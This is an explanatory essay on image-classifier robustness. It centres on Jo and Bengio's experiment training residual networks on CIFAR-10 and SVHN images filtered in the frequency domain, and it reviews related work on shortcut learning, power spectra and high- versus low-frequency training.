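# Do image networks learn surface statistics or abstract shape? The evidence from frequency filtering

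## Image frequencies, and two ways a network could get the answer right

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as dog, truck or the digit 7. Since 2012 the standard way to build one has been to train a deep neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, on photographs that people have labelled. Training gradually changes the values until the network's labels mostly match the people's. In the 2010s the usual design was the convolutional network (CNN), which applies small learned filters at every position of the image in a series of layers.

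These networks quickly became accurate. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs sorted 50,000 unseen photographs into 1,000 classes, and an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the program's top five guesses. Wichmann and Geirhos report in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) that the best error rate fell from 25.8% in 2011 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep network first won, and that later networks brought it below 1%.

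Over the same years, researchers found that changes to an image that hardly matter to a person could make a network give the wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the small change to an image that would most increase a network's error. The changed image looked nearly the same as the original, but the network mislabeled it. Such a change, computed to make a particular network fail, is called an adversarial perturbation. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

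By 2017, the best classifiers scored very well on new photographs but failed on some photographs that a person would classify easily. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, took these failures as a serious reason to doubt that the networks had learned concepts such as "dog", and asked how a network without such concepts could score so well. In their view, a network could score well either by learning high-level abstractions, as researchers would like, or by picking up superficial cues that happen to be present in both the training and test photographs. They hypothesized that networks tend to rely on the superficial cues.

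### What a test score measures

Test accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly. Researchers commonly split one collection of labelled photographs at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other. A network that has only memorised its training images will do poorly on this test, because memorised answers do not help with new images. But a network that relies on some accidental regularity of the whole collection can still score well, because a random split leaves that regularity in both parts.

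A toy case from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, makes this concrete. The task is to tell stars from moons. In the training images every star sits at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. A test set made in the same way cannot separate the three. The simple network that the researchers trained had learned location, and when they moved the shapes around, its accuracy dropped to guessing. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the intended answer. People assume it is shape because they arrive with that expectation. (A convolutional network would have escaped this particular trap, since its design rules out a rule based on location. It has no such protection against other accidents.)

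Real image collections also contain accidental correlations. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals.

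All of these failures appear under distribution shift, when the test images differ systematically from the training images. In the notation of *Dive into Deep Learning*'s *Environment and Distribution Shift*, the training examples come from a distribution $p_S(\mathbf{x}, y)$ over images and labels, and the test examples come from a different one. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) say that perhaps the simplest explanation for the failures is that training does not reward a network for withstanding a shift. They point to an experiment with handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel gave away the answer. A network could do its assigned task perfectly by using only that pixel, but it would then fail on images without it.

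Surface statistics are patterns of pixels or frequencies that predict the label within a dataset but can change while the object stays recognisable to people. In practice, Jo and Bengio treat two collections of images as sharing the same abstract concepts if people can recognise the same objects in both. They give no separate definition of an abstract concept, so their argument depends heavily on recognisability.

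A regularity in images is superficial if it can occur without the object, or the object without it, not simply because it is statistical. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that networks classify new images successfully because images have a particular statistical structure, and that the difference between dogs and cats itself appears as correlations among many pixels at once. On that view, even a network that had learned "dog" perfectly would have learned a statistic.

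A network might recognize an object by its shape or its texture. Shape is the object's global form, including its outline and the arrangement of its parts. Texture is the local pattern of its surface, such as fur or brick. When shown an image that combines the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, networks trained on ImageNet have tended to label it "elephant".

### Writing an image as a sum of waves

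To disturb surface statistics without changing the object in an image, Jo and Bengio altered the image's spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image, measured in cycles per image. A sky that brightens gradually from one side to the other is mostly low frequency. Fine detail and sharp edges need high frequencies.

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. It gives how much of each frequency the image contains and at what phase, meaning where the wave's peaks fall (Fleet and Jepson, 2005, *Notes on Fourier Analysis*). For example, the row of eight pixels below is the sum of an average brightness of 100, a slow wave that completes one cycle across the row, and a fast wave that changes sign at every pixel.

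| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Slow wave | 40 | 28 | 0 | −28 | −40 | −28 | 0 | 28 |
| Fast wave | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| **Row of pixels** | 150 | 118 | 110 | 62 | 70 | 62 | 110 | 118 |
| **Fast wave removed** | 140 | 128 | 100 | 72 | 60 | 72 | 100 | 128 |

We can measure how much of the fast wave is in the row using only the pixel values. We multiply the eight values by +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, then add the results, which gives 150 − 118 + 110 − 62 + 70 − 62 + 110 − 118 = 80. Dividing by eight gives 10, the height of the fast wave. The average and the slow wave contribute nothing because their positive and negative terms cancel. The same procedure with a slow wave as the multiplier recovers the slow wave. Subtracting the fast wave from the row gives the last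 line of the table, where the broad layout (bright at the ends, dark in the middle) is intact.

The example also shows how a frequency could become a surface statistic. In a collection where the fast wave starts bright in every row labelled "cat" and dark in every row labelled "dog", a classifier could compute that one alternating sum, answer "cat" for +80 and "dog" for −80, and score 100% on any test set from the same collection. If the fast wave is removed, the sum is zero for every row and the classifier can only guess.

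For a whole image $X$, with $H$ rows and $W$ columns of pixels, the two-dimensional transform is

$$\mathcal{F}(X)[k,l] = \Big(\sum_{h,\,w} X[h,w]\; e^{-2\pi i \,(kw/W \,+\, lh/H)}\Big) \Big/ \sqrt{HW}$$

Here $k$ counts the cycles across the image and $l$ the cycles down it, so together they set the wave's frequency and direction. The exponential is a compact way to write the wave, a cosine and a sine together. The sum runs over every row $h$ and every column $w$, both counted from zero. As in the alternating sum above, it multiplies each pixel by the wave's value at that pixel and adds up the products. Dividing by $\sqrt{HW}$ only sets the scale. Each result is a complex number whose size is the wave's strength (its amplitude) and whose angle is its phase. The square of the amplitude is the power at that frequency. The transform loses no information, so an inverse transform can recover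 the original pixels exactly.

Filtering takes three steps. Transform the image, multiply each wave by 1 to keep it or 0 to delete it, and transform back:

$$X_{\text{filtered}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(X) \circ M\big)$$

The mask $M$ is a grid of ones and zeros, and $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. A low-pass filter's mask has ones only at the low frequencies, and a high-pass filter's mask has ones only at the high frequencies. The details vary by paper. For example, Jo and Bengio keep a disc of low frequencies, while Yin and colleagues keep a square.

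Surface statistics occur at low frequencies as well as high ones. A single bright pixel, like the one that identified the digits, contains every frequency in equal strength, and the green background common in pictures of cows is mostly low-frequency. Objects also span many frequencies, so no frequency mask cleanly separates an object from the incidental details around it.

### Why so much can go missing

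Photographs of the world divide their power among the frequencies in a regular way. Researchers have known this since at least 1987, and *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) calls the pattern a remarkably robust property of natural images. With $k$ now standing for frequency in any direction, the power is roughly

$$S(k) = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}$$

where $A$ depends on the overall contrast and $\eta$ is a small correction. Batterman and Woodward go through one measurement in detail. Ruderman and Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey state park and found $\eta = 0.19$. When Ruderman reduced every picture to pure black and white, a drastic change, $\eta$ moved only to 0.20. Leaving $\eta$ aside, power falls as one over frequency squared: double the frequency, and each wave has about a quarter of the power.

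Ruderman explains the power law by treating an image as a set of objects that partly cover one another, like cardboard cut-outs of many sizes dropped onto a plane. Each cut-out is a single shade of grey, so brightness is constant within it and jumps at its border. With the right mix of sizes, the picture has the same statistics at every scale, which produces the power law.

The exponent depends on what the image shows. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports 2.0 ± 0.1 for patches of a natural scene. *Image statistics substantiate Gaudí's naturalistic design principles* reports slopes for amplitude, which must be doubled to convert them to power. The converted exponents are about 2.0 for natural scenes and 3.1 for contemporary buildings, so fine detail is weaker in the buildings.

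If a 32 by 32 pixel image follows the one-over-frequency-squared rule exactly, a filter that passes only the waves of up to eight cycles per image removes about four fifths of the waves but keeps about three quarters of the variation in brightness. Jo and Bengio rely on this concentration of power at low frequencies when they say that certain kinds of filtering preserve much of what people see in a picture.

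It is a good reason to expect recognisable images, though it falls short of a guarantee.

The law describes how much brightness varies at each frequency, but people may need some of the frequencies where it varies little to name an object. Power is also a poor guide to what an image shows. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* notes that the power spectrum hardly reflects how different one patch looks from another. Batterman and Woodward add that correlations between pairs of pixels, which determine the power spectrum, are enough to judge whether two pixels belong to the same object but not to tell a dog from a cat.

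### Recognisable and imperceptible

A change leaves an object recognisable if people can still name it. Adversarial perturbations often meet the stricter standard of being imperceptible. Wichmann and Geirhos define an adversarial image as $i + \delta$, where the network classifies the image $i$ correctly but mislabels $i + \delta$, and the size of the change $\delta$ stays below a small limit $\epsilon$. In their example, no pixel of a photograph of bananas changes by more than 1% of the brightness range, and a standard network labels the result a crocodile. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) likewise describes pairs of images that look identical to the human eye.

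A low-pass filter, by contrast, is not designed to fool a particular network, and the blur it causes is often easy to see. Even in the eight-pixel row, removing the fast wave changed every pixel's brightness by 10, about 4% of the usual range of 0 to 255.

The literature often conflates the two standards. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the interesting adversarial examples as those that "can confuse a model but not a human (i.e., imperceptible perturbations)". A heavily blurred dog that everyone still calls a dog would meet the first half of that description but not the second. *DeepFool* (2015) is more careful. It defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the network's label, and calls such changes "often imperceptible". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) treats indistinguishability as a separate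 condition, and reports that a search found no compelling case of a real product or system in which an attacker would strictly need it.

Whether people can tell two images apart affects what a researcher has to prove. If they cannot, they will name both equally well, and a network that labels the two differently has made an error that people would not make. If they can see the change, they may make more mistakes or take longer, and only a test with people can show how much the change affects their performance.

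Jo and Bengio require that a person's ability to recognise the object survive the filtering "almost exactly", and they claim that it does. They acknowledge that their filters add visible artefacts, degrade the image and sometimes distort its colours. Their evidence that the objects remain recognisable is a set of sample pictures for readers to judge by eye. They measured how much filtering hurt the networks' performance but ran no experiment with people.

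## Jo and Bengio's experiment with filtered training and test sets

Jo and Bengio set out to test the hypothesis that deep networks tend to learn surface statistics rather than higher-level abstractions. In their view, adversarial perturbations work by destroying these superficial cues. They drew on earlier work by Torralba and Oliva (2003), who had used image statistics to predict whether a natural scene contained a given object. They also drew on Pinto and colleagues (2011), who had placed computer-drawn objects on improbable backgrounds, such as a car floating at an angle over grass, and suspected that vision programs rely heavily on the background.

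The word "tend" makes the hypothesis a claim of degree. Elsewhere in the paper, Jo and Bengio go further and describe their results as evidence that current networks "are not actually learning high level abstractions".

To test the hypothesis, they needed a way to turn a set of photographs into a second set that meets three conditions:

1. People can recognise the objects almost exactly as well as before.
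2. The two sets have qualitatively different image statistics.
3. A network trained on one set makes noticeably more errors on the other.

Jo and Bengio's criteria for a good change to the images include producing a test gap, which is really a result because it depends on how the networks behave. Their experiment can therefore show that some recognisable change hurts networks badly, but not how much a typical one would.

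The condition on image statistics also gets stricter by the end of the paper, where the two sets must differ *only* in superficial ways. That is hard to guarantee with a filter, because a low-pass filter also blurs real features of the object, such as a cat's whiskers.

### Why not use negatives?

Earlier in 2017, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues had tried a simpler change in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*. They scaled pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and replaced each value $x$ with $1 - x$, which swaps light and dark. Accuracy fell from 84.01% to 47.88% for their best network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and from 98.54% to 12.66% for a network on German traffic signs.

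They also tested ten volunteers, who matched traffic signs to a sheet of examples without knowing that some of the pictures would be negatives. The volunteers' accuracy was 98.48% on ordinary colour signs and 97.31% on negatives.

Jo and Bengio objected that people also find negative images harder to recognise. They cite Hayes, Morrone and Burr (1986), who found negatives containing low frequencies considerably more difficult to recognise than the matching positives. If people struggle too, a network's failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the concept. They thought filtering was better founded, because most of the power in a natural image lies in the low and middle frequencies, which a filter can preserve. They also wanted stronger networks, and theirs reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

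Their objection is reasonable for photographs in general, though the volunteers hardly noticed the difference on traffic signs, which have bold and simple shapes. Neither team tested people on altered CIFAR-10 photographs, so the two studies' only human data come from traffic signs, the less suitable images.

The two methods also change different statistics. Taking a negative reverses the sign of every wave in the image except the average brightness but keeps each wave's strength, so the power spectrum is unchanged. A filter deletes some waves and leaves the strength and phase of the others unchanged.

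### The two filters

Jo and Bengio used two collections of 32 by 32 pixel colour images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They made two filtered copies of each collection, here called "radial" and "random" after the filters.

The radial filter is a low-pass filter. Jo and Bengio first rearranged the transform so that the average brightness sits in the middle of the grid, at position (16, 16), with frequency increasing outwards. They then kept a disc of radius $r$ around the middle:

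$$M_r[i,j] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sqrt{(i-16)^2 + (j-16)^2} \le r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Jo and Bengio set the filter's radius to 11 for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for SVHN. The disc of radius 11 contains 377 of the 1,024 frequencies, or 37%, and the disc of radius 4.25 contains 61, or 6%. The shortest wavelength the filter keeps is about 2.9 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 pixels on SVHN.

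The images lose less than these counts suggest. If power were exactly proportional to one over frequency squared, the CIFAR-10 filter would keep about 85% of the variation in brightness and the SVHN filter a little under 60%.

The mask jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the disc, and this abrupt cut-off leaves ripples beside sharp edges in the picture. For example, if an image has brightness 50 in its left half and 150 in its right half, the SVHN filter changes the first eight pixels to the right of the border from 150 to 113, 135, 151, 159, 159, 154, 147 and 143. The border becomes a ramp, and the flat area next to it now has a bright band followed by a darker one. A blur that fades out the high frequencies gradually would soften the border without the ripples.

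The radial images lack fine detail and contain ripples that ordinary photographs do not have. Either difference could cause a network to fail on them.

The random filter deletes each frequency with probability 0.1, wherever it lies in the grid:

$$M_p[c,i,j] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } 0.1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the colour channel (red, green or blue). Jo and Bengio drew this mask once and applied it to every image, so every image in the random set is missing the same frequencies. About 102 are missing per channel on average, and they differ between channels. A wave that is missing from red but present in green and blue leaves coloured stripes, which fits their remark that some random masks visibly distort the colours.

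How much damage a random mask does depends heavily on which grid points it removes. Under the one-over-frequency-squared rule, the four points closest to the middle hold about a fifth of all the variation in brightness, so a mask that removes even one of them does far more damage than a mask that misses all four. The published results use a single random mask for each dataset.

It is also unclear exactly what Jo and Bengio's random filter removed. In a real photograph, nearly every wave takes up two mirror-image points of the frequency grid, and a filter has to treat both alike or the inverse transform will not give an ordinary image. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) built this symmetry into the filter they trained in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Jo and Bengio's formula draws each point independently, and they do not explain what they did with mismatched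 pairs. If they kept only the real part of the result, about 18% of the waves lost half their strength and only 1% vanished, instead of a tenth of all frequencies being deleted.

Jo and Bengio chose the radius and the drop probability so that the objects would stay recognisable. They say the artefacts on CIFAR-10 tend to fall in the background or do little harm to the object. They left out MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, because filtering made the digits very hard to recognise. Whether a filtered object stays recognisable therefore depends on the images and the settings, so researchers have to check.

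### Networks and training

All the networks were residual networks, a kind of convolutional network designed to be very deep. The layers come in small blocks, and each block computes a correction that it adds to its input. If the ideal output for an input $x$ is $H(x)$, the block only has to learn $H(x) - x$ (Ho-Phuoc, 2018, *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*). This helps with an earlier problem in very deep networks, where adding layers could increase the error on the training images. Jo and Bengio used "bottleneck" blocks, which place one layer of 3 by 3 filters between two layers of 1 by 1 filters. They built two versions of the network, with 92 and 200 layers.

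For each dataset and depth, they trained four networks: one on unfiltered images, one on radial images, one on random images and one on all three sets combined. They tested every network on all three test sets, which gave 48 error rates from 16 networks.

Jo and Bengio trained the networks for 40 passes through the data on SVHN, 100 on CIFAR-10, and 120 on the combined CIFAR-10 set. On CIFAR-10 they also flipped and shifted the training images at random, a common way to enlarge a small dataset. The test gap is a network's highest error rate on the three test sets minus its lowest.

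### Results

The table gives the error rates of the 200-layer networks, in percent.

| Dataset | Training images | Unfiltered test | Radial test | Random test | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unfiltered | 5.22 | 23.37 | 11.26 | 18.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Radial | 6.35 | 7.07 | 17.09 | 10.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 6.47 | 34.19 | 5.90 | 28.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | All three | 5.37 | 7.25 | 6.30 | 1.88 |
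| SVHN | Unfiltered | 1.88 | 8.31 | 2.42 | 6.43 |
| SVHN | Radial | 3.56 | 4.90 | 4.77 | 1.34 |
| SVHN | Random | 2.95 | 9.85 | 1.96 | 7.89 |
| SVHN | All three | 1.94 | 4.87 | 2.06 | 2.93 |

A network trained on unfiltered CIFAR-10 photographs mislabelled 5.22% of the 10,000 test images. It mislabelled 23.37% of the same images after radial filtering and 11.26% after random filtering. The network trained on randomly filtered images had the largest gap in error between test sets, the 28 points that Jo and Bengio mention in their abstract. It mislabelled 34.19% of the radially filtered images.

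These are large failures, but every network still did much better than chance. Guessing among ten equally common classes would be correct 10% of the time, while the worst network in the table classified about two thirds of the images correctly.

The failures are also asymmetric. Error rose by 18 points when the network trained on unfiltered images was tested on radial ones, but hardly changed in the reverse case. The radial training images contained no detail finer than 11 cycles per image, yet the network trained on them made 6.35% errors on ordinary photographs, close to the 5.22% of the network trained on ordinary photographs. It even did slightly better on ordinary photographs than on new radial images.

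Jo and Bengio take this as a sign that the filtered sets are perceptually close to the originals. The evidence is indirect at best, because it concerns what networks can do with the images, not what people see in them. The result does show that a network can classify these photographs well after learning only from their lower frequencies. Networks trained on the full images had the same lower frequencies available but came to depend on something else as well.

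Jo and Bengio report that training on radial SVHN images has a "regularization benefit", with nearly 1.5 points less error on unfiltered digits than on radial ones. This compares one network's error on two test sets, so it does not show that radial training is better than training on unfiltered images. Error on unfiltered digits was 1.88% after unfiltered training and 3.56% after radial training.

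Later papers summarise the finding in different ways. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, conclude only that networks trained on images with different frequency content seem to have learned different patterns. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, give a middle reading, in which networks generalise partly through the meaning of an image and partly through its surface statistics. (They went on to apply both filters to MNIST, the dataset that Jo and Bengio had excluded.)

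*Dissecting the High Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Abello, 2021) credits Jo and Bengio as the first to show a bias towards higher frequencies.

A bias towards high frequencies fits only part of the table. The random filter removes low and high frequencies alike, and it still doubled the errors of the network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The radial images contained no high frequencies, so the network trained on them could not have learned such a bias, yet it made even more errors on the random images (17.09%). A dependence on whatever frequencies the training set contained would account for all of these results.

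### Does a deeper network do better?

Jo and Bengio found little sign that deeper networks, which have more steps between the pixels and the label, learn more about the object itself. For networks trained on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images, the test gap was 20.21 points with 92 layers and 18.15 with 200. For networks trained on random images, it was 28.27 points with 92 layers and 28.29 with 200.

One number in their 92-layer results looks like a mistake. For the SVHN network trained on random images, they give error rates of 4.01%, 11.90% and 2.04% and a gap of 7.89 points, but by their own definition the gap is 11.90 − 2.04 = 9.86. With that correction, going to 200 layers narrowed the gap by about two points, whereas the printed numbers show no change. Their conclusion still holds, because two points out of ten is a modest gain for more than twice the layers.

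Hosseini and colleagues had found much the same with negative images, using far shallower networks. Increasing the number of layers from five to nine raised accuracy on negative CIFAR-10 images from 38.55% to 47.88%, but accuracy on ordinary images rose too. The gap between the two shrank from 39.7 percentage points to 36.1.

There is some theory to suggest why depth would not free a network from its training frequencies. Godfrey and colleagues analysed a simplified convolutional network whose layers only multiply and add. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, and Jo and Bengio used one as well. In the simplest case, with a single colour channel and a single output, the whole network reduces to one weight $\hat{v}_{ij}$ for each frequency, and the penalty on these weights is proportional to

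$$\sum_{i,j} |\hat{v}_{ij}|^{2/L}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. With one layer, the penalty is the ordinary sum of squares, which tolerates many small weights. As $L$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, and it becomes cheaper to put large weights on a few frequencies and none on the rest. The frequencies worth keeping are the ones that are strong in the training images.

Real networks are not this simple, so Godfrey and colleagues also trained ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and on a high-pass filtered copy of it. The networks' sensitivity to each frequency followed the frequency statistics of their training images, and the match was closer in deeper networks.

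All of Jo and Bengio's networks used the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. A different seed gives a slightly different network. To measure this variation, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a smaller residual network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

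Luck matters more when the test images differ from the training images. For networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimates that the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. Nobody has repeated the measurement for Jo and Bengio's filters, but luck could not plausibly explain a gap of 18 points. The two-point effect of depth is less certain. It is probably more than chance, but it rests on one network of each depth.

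### How much of the gap is lost information?

A filter removes information, so any network should make some extra errors on filtered images, however it was trained. The rest come from the mismatch between training and test images. Jo and Bengio do not separate the two sources of error, but their table allows a rough split, with the network trained on radial images as the baseline. Because that network could adapt to these images during training, the errors it still makes on them indicate how much the filter itself reduces accuracy.

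Write $E(a, b)$ for the error of a network trained on images of type $a$ and tested on type $b$. Then

$$E(\text{unf}, \text{rad}) - E(\text{unf}, \text{unf}) = \underbrace{E(\text{rad}, \text{rad}) - E(\text{unf}, \text{unf})}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{E(\text{unf}, \text{rad}) - E(\text{rad}, \text{rad})}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

For the 200-layer network on CIFAR-10, lost information accounts for 7.07 − 5.22 = 1.85 points of error and the mismatch accounts for 23.37 − 7.07 = 16.30. The same subtractions can be done for the random filter and for SVHN. Jo and Bengio report the two gaps for the radial filter, 18.15 and 6.43 points, but the split between lost information and mismatch is calculated here from their error rates.

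| Dataset and filter | Rise in error | Lost information | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radial | 18.15 | 1.85 | 16.30 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 6.04 | 0.68 | 5.36 |
| SVHN, radial | 6.43 | 3.02 | 3.41 |
| SVHN, random | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

On CIFAR-10, then, about nine tenths of the radial gap comes from the mismatch between training and test images. This supports Jo and Bengio's view that the filtered picture keeps most of the information a network needs to name the object, but a network trained on ordinary photographs fails to use it.

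On SVHN, by contrast, nearly half of the gap comes from lost information, which is not surprising because the filter keeps only 61 of 1,024 frequencies. Jo and Bengio describe the results on the two datasets as nearly identical in quality, and the pattern of errors is indeed similar. But the SVHN gap is much weaker evidence that networks depend on surface statistics.

This split depends on the baseline. A better network might lose less than 1.85 points on radial images, which would make the share due to mismatch even larger. Results for the 92-layer networks are almost the same, with 2.37 points due to lost information and 17.84 due to mismatch on CIFAR-10, and 3.12 and 3.34 on SVHN.

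Mismatch also covers both errors caused by the loss of fine detail that the network relied on and errors caused by the ripples. The subtraction doesn't separate the two.

### Training on all three versions at once

The simplest remedy is to include the filtered images in the training set, and it works very well. After training on all three versions of CIFAR-10 together, the 200-layer network had an error rate of 5.37% on unfiltered images, 7.25% on radially filtered ones and 6.30% on randomly filtered ones. Networks trained on only one version had error rates of 5.22%, 7.07% and 5.90% on that version, so the jointly trained network came within half a point of each. Its test gap was 1.88 points, almost all of it because radially filtered images are harder to classify even for a network trained only on them.

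Jo and Bengio think it far more likely that this network has acquired "a superficial robustness to the varying image statistics" than that it has learned the concepts. They reason by analogy with adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarially perturbed images so that it resists them. A network trained against one method of making perturbations may not withstand another. Similarly, they suggest, some further change to the images might produce a new gap.

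Jo and Bengio did not test the combined network on a new filter. A second draw of the random mask would have been an easy test, since it deletes different frequencies from the mask used in training, and a high-pass filter would have been a harder one. Their doubt about the combined network is therefore a prediction, and their tables contain no direct evidence for or against it.

This is in some tension with another part of the paper, where Jo and Bengio stress that it is unfair to compare a network's performance on unfamiliar images with a person's, because people live with an enormous range of lighting, viewpoints and partly hidden objects. If varied experience is what makes people so robust, then a more varied training set looks like a small step in the same direction, and it is not obvious why the robustness a network gains from it should count as superficial. One possible answer is that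 people also cope with changes they have never met before. The experiment was not designed to settle whether people can do this with these filters, or whether a network that lacks this ability has no concept of a dog.

### Limits of the design

The most serious gap in the evidence is that Jo and Bengio did not test people. Even a test on the unfiltered images would have helped, because people do not score 100% on CIFAR-10. Ho-Phuoc asked 60 students to classify the test images, with six students for each image and no time limit, and they averaged 93.91%, slightly below the 200-layer network. The network then made 1,815 more errors on the radial images, and without human answers to the same images, we cannot know how many of those errors people would also make.

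The CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, and a row of 32 pixels can't hold a wave of more than 16 cycles. The "high" frequencies that the filter removes therefore start just above 11 cycles per image and, along a row, end at 16. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a common size for ImageNet networks, waves of 11 to 16 cycles per image are 14 to 20 pixels long. Features of that size aren't fine detail, and could well include the legs of a horse or the wing of an airplane. The CIFAR-10 results therefore don't carry over directly to claims about fur, brick and other fine textures in larger pictures.

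Every network in Jo and Bengio's study is a residual network of the same design. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer residual network. Their result extends the finding to another research group but hardly to another kind of network. Accuracy fell from about 92% on the original test images to 62.4% with a radial filter and 43.0% with a random one. It was 62.8% on negatives of the images, about the same as with the radial filter, while removing the colour lowered it by only about four points.

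Both filters hurt performance more than they had in Jo and Bengio's experiment, and the order reversed, with the random filter now much worse than the radial one. Wang and colleagues show their masks as pictures without giving a radius or drop probability, so the cause could be stronger filtering, a different network or an unlucky draw of the random mask.

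## Training and testing networks on separate frequency bands

Jo and Bengio never trained a network on high frequencies alone, so their results don't show how much information about the label those frequencies carry. One way to measure this is to train a network on images that contain only a single frequency band and count how many new images it labels correctly.

### What a network can do with one band

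Yin and colleagues trained networks on severely filtered ImageNet images and tested them on images filtered in the same way. Networks given only the lowest frequencies, which show a photograph as blobs of colour, labelled more than 30% of the test images correctly, and networks given only high frequencies labelled more than 50% correctly. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so both bands carry a good deal of information about the label.

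The high-frequency result is more surprising because the pictures look almost blank. Yin and colleagues had to stretch the contrast by subtracting each picture's average brightness and dividing by its standard deviation so that readers could see anything in the printed version.

Stretching the contrast adds no information, so anything a reader can make out in the stretched picture was already in the blank-looking one. The high-frequency content may therefore be hard to see mainly because it is faint, rather than because people cannot use that kind of pattern. Yin and colleagues call the information "unrecognizable to humans", but they judged this by eye and did not ask anyone to name the objects in either version.

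They also trained networks with milder filters as a permanent first step. On ImageNet, one such filter kept a 45-by-45 square of low frequencies, about 4% of those in a 224-pixel image, and removed everything above 22 cycles per image across or down. Accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 70.8%. On CIFAR-10, a filter that kept 22% of the frequencies lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 92.4%. A network can therefore do without most of the high frequencies, losing about five points of accuracy, if it trains without them.

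Yin and colleagues found that accuracy falls much faster when they remove low frequencies than when they remove high ones. Even so, some of the very lowest frequencies can be removed without reducing accuracy. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed low frequencies from both the training and test images of CIFAR-10. They used the discrete cosine transform, which is similar to the Fourier transform but builds an image from cosine waves alone, and deleted the waves in diagonal groups, starting from the lowest. Accuracy was highest with six groups removed, or 21 of the 1,024 waves in each colour channel. It rose by 0.6 points, against a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs. If power falls as one over frequency squared, those 21 waves hold about half of the variation in brightness.

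Several frequency bands therefore each seem to contain enough information to name the object in a small photograph. The experiments show that a network can learn from high frequencies when it has nothing else, but not that it will do so when it has the whole photograph.

### Why high-frequency training fails on whole photographs

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, got a result that looks like the opposite of Yin and colleagues'. They split each CIFAR-10 image at a radius $r$ in the frequency grid into a low part, which contains every wave within the radius, and a high part, which contains the rest. They then rescaled the pixels of one part to the usual range, trained an 18-layer residual network on it, and tested the network on the original photographs.

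| Radius $r$ | Frequencies in the low part | Accuracy on originals after training on the low part | Accuracy on originals after training on the high part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 19% | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 43% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 78% | 77.1% | 12.8% |

At every radius except the smallest, training on high frequencies gave accuracy close to chance, which is 10%. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, training on low frequencies gave between 55% and 84% accuracy, and training on high frequencies gave between 11% and 19%. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that low frequencies are much more "generalizable" than high ones.

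The two studies disagree much less than it appears, because they used different test images. Yin and colleagues tested each network on the kind of image it had trained on, so their error for high-frequency images is $E(\text{high}, \text{high})$ in the notation used earlier for Jo and Bengio's errors. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained networks on filtered images and tested them on unfiltered ones, which gives $E(\text{high}, \text{unf})$. This second error reflects the mismatch between training and test images as well as any lack of information in the high frequencies.

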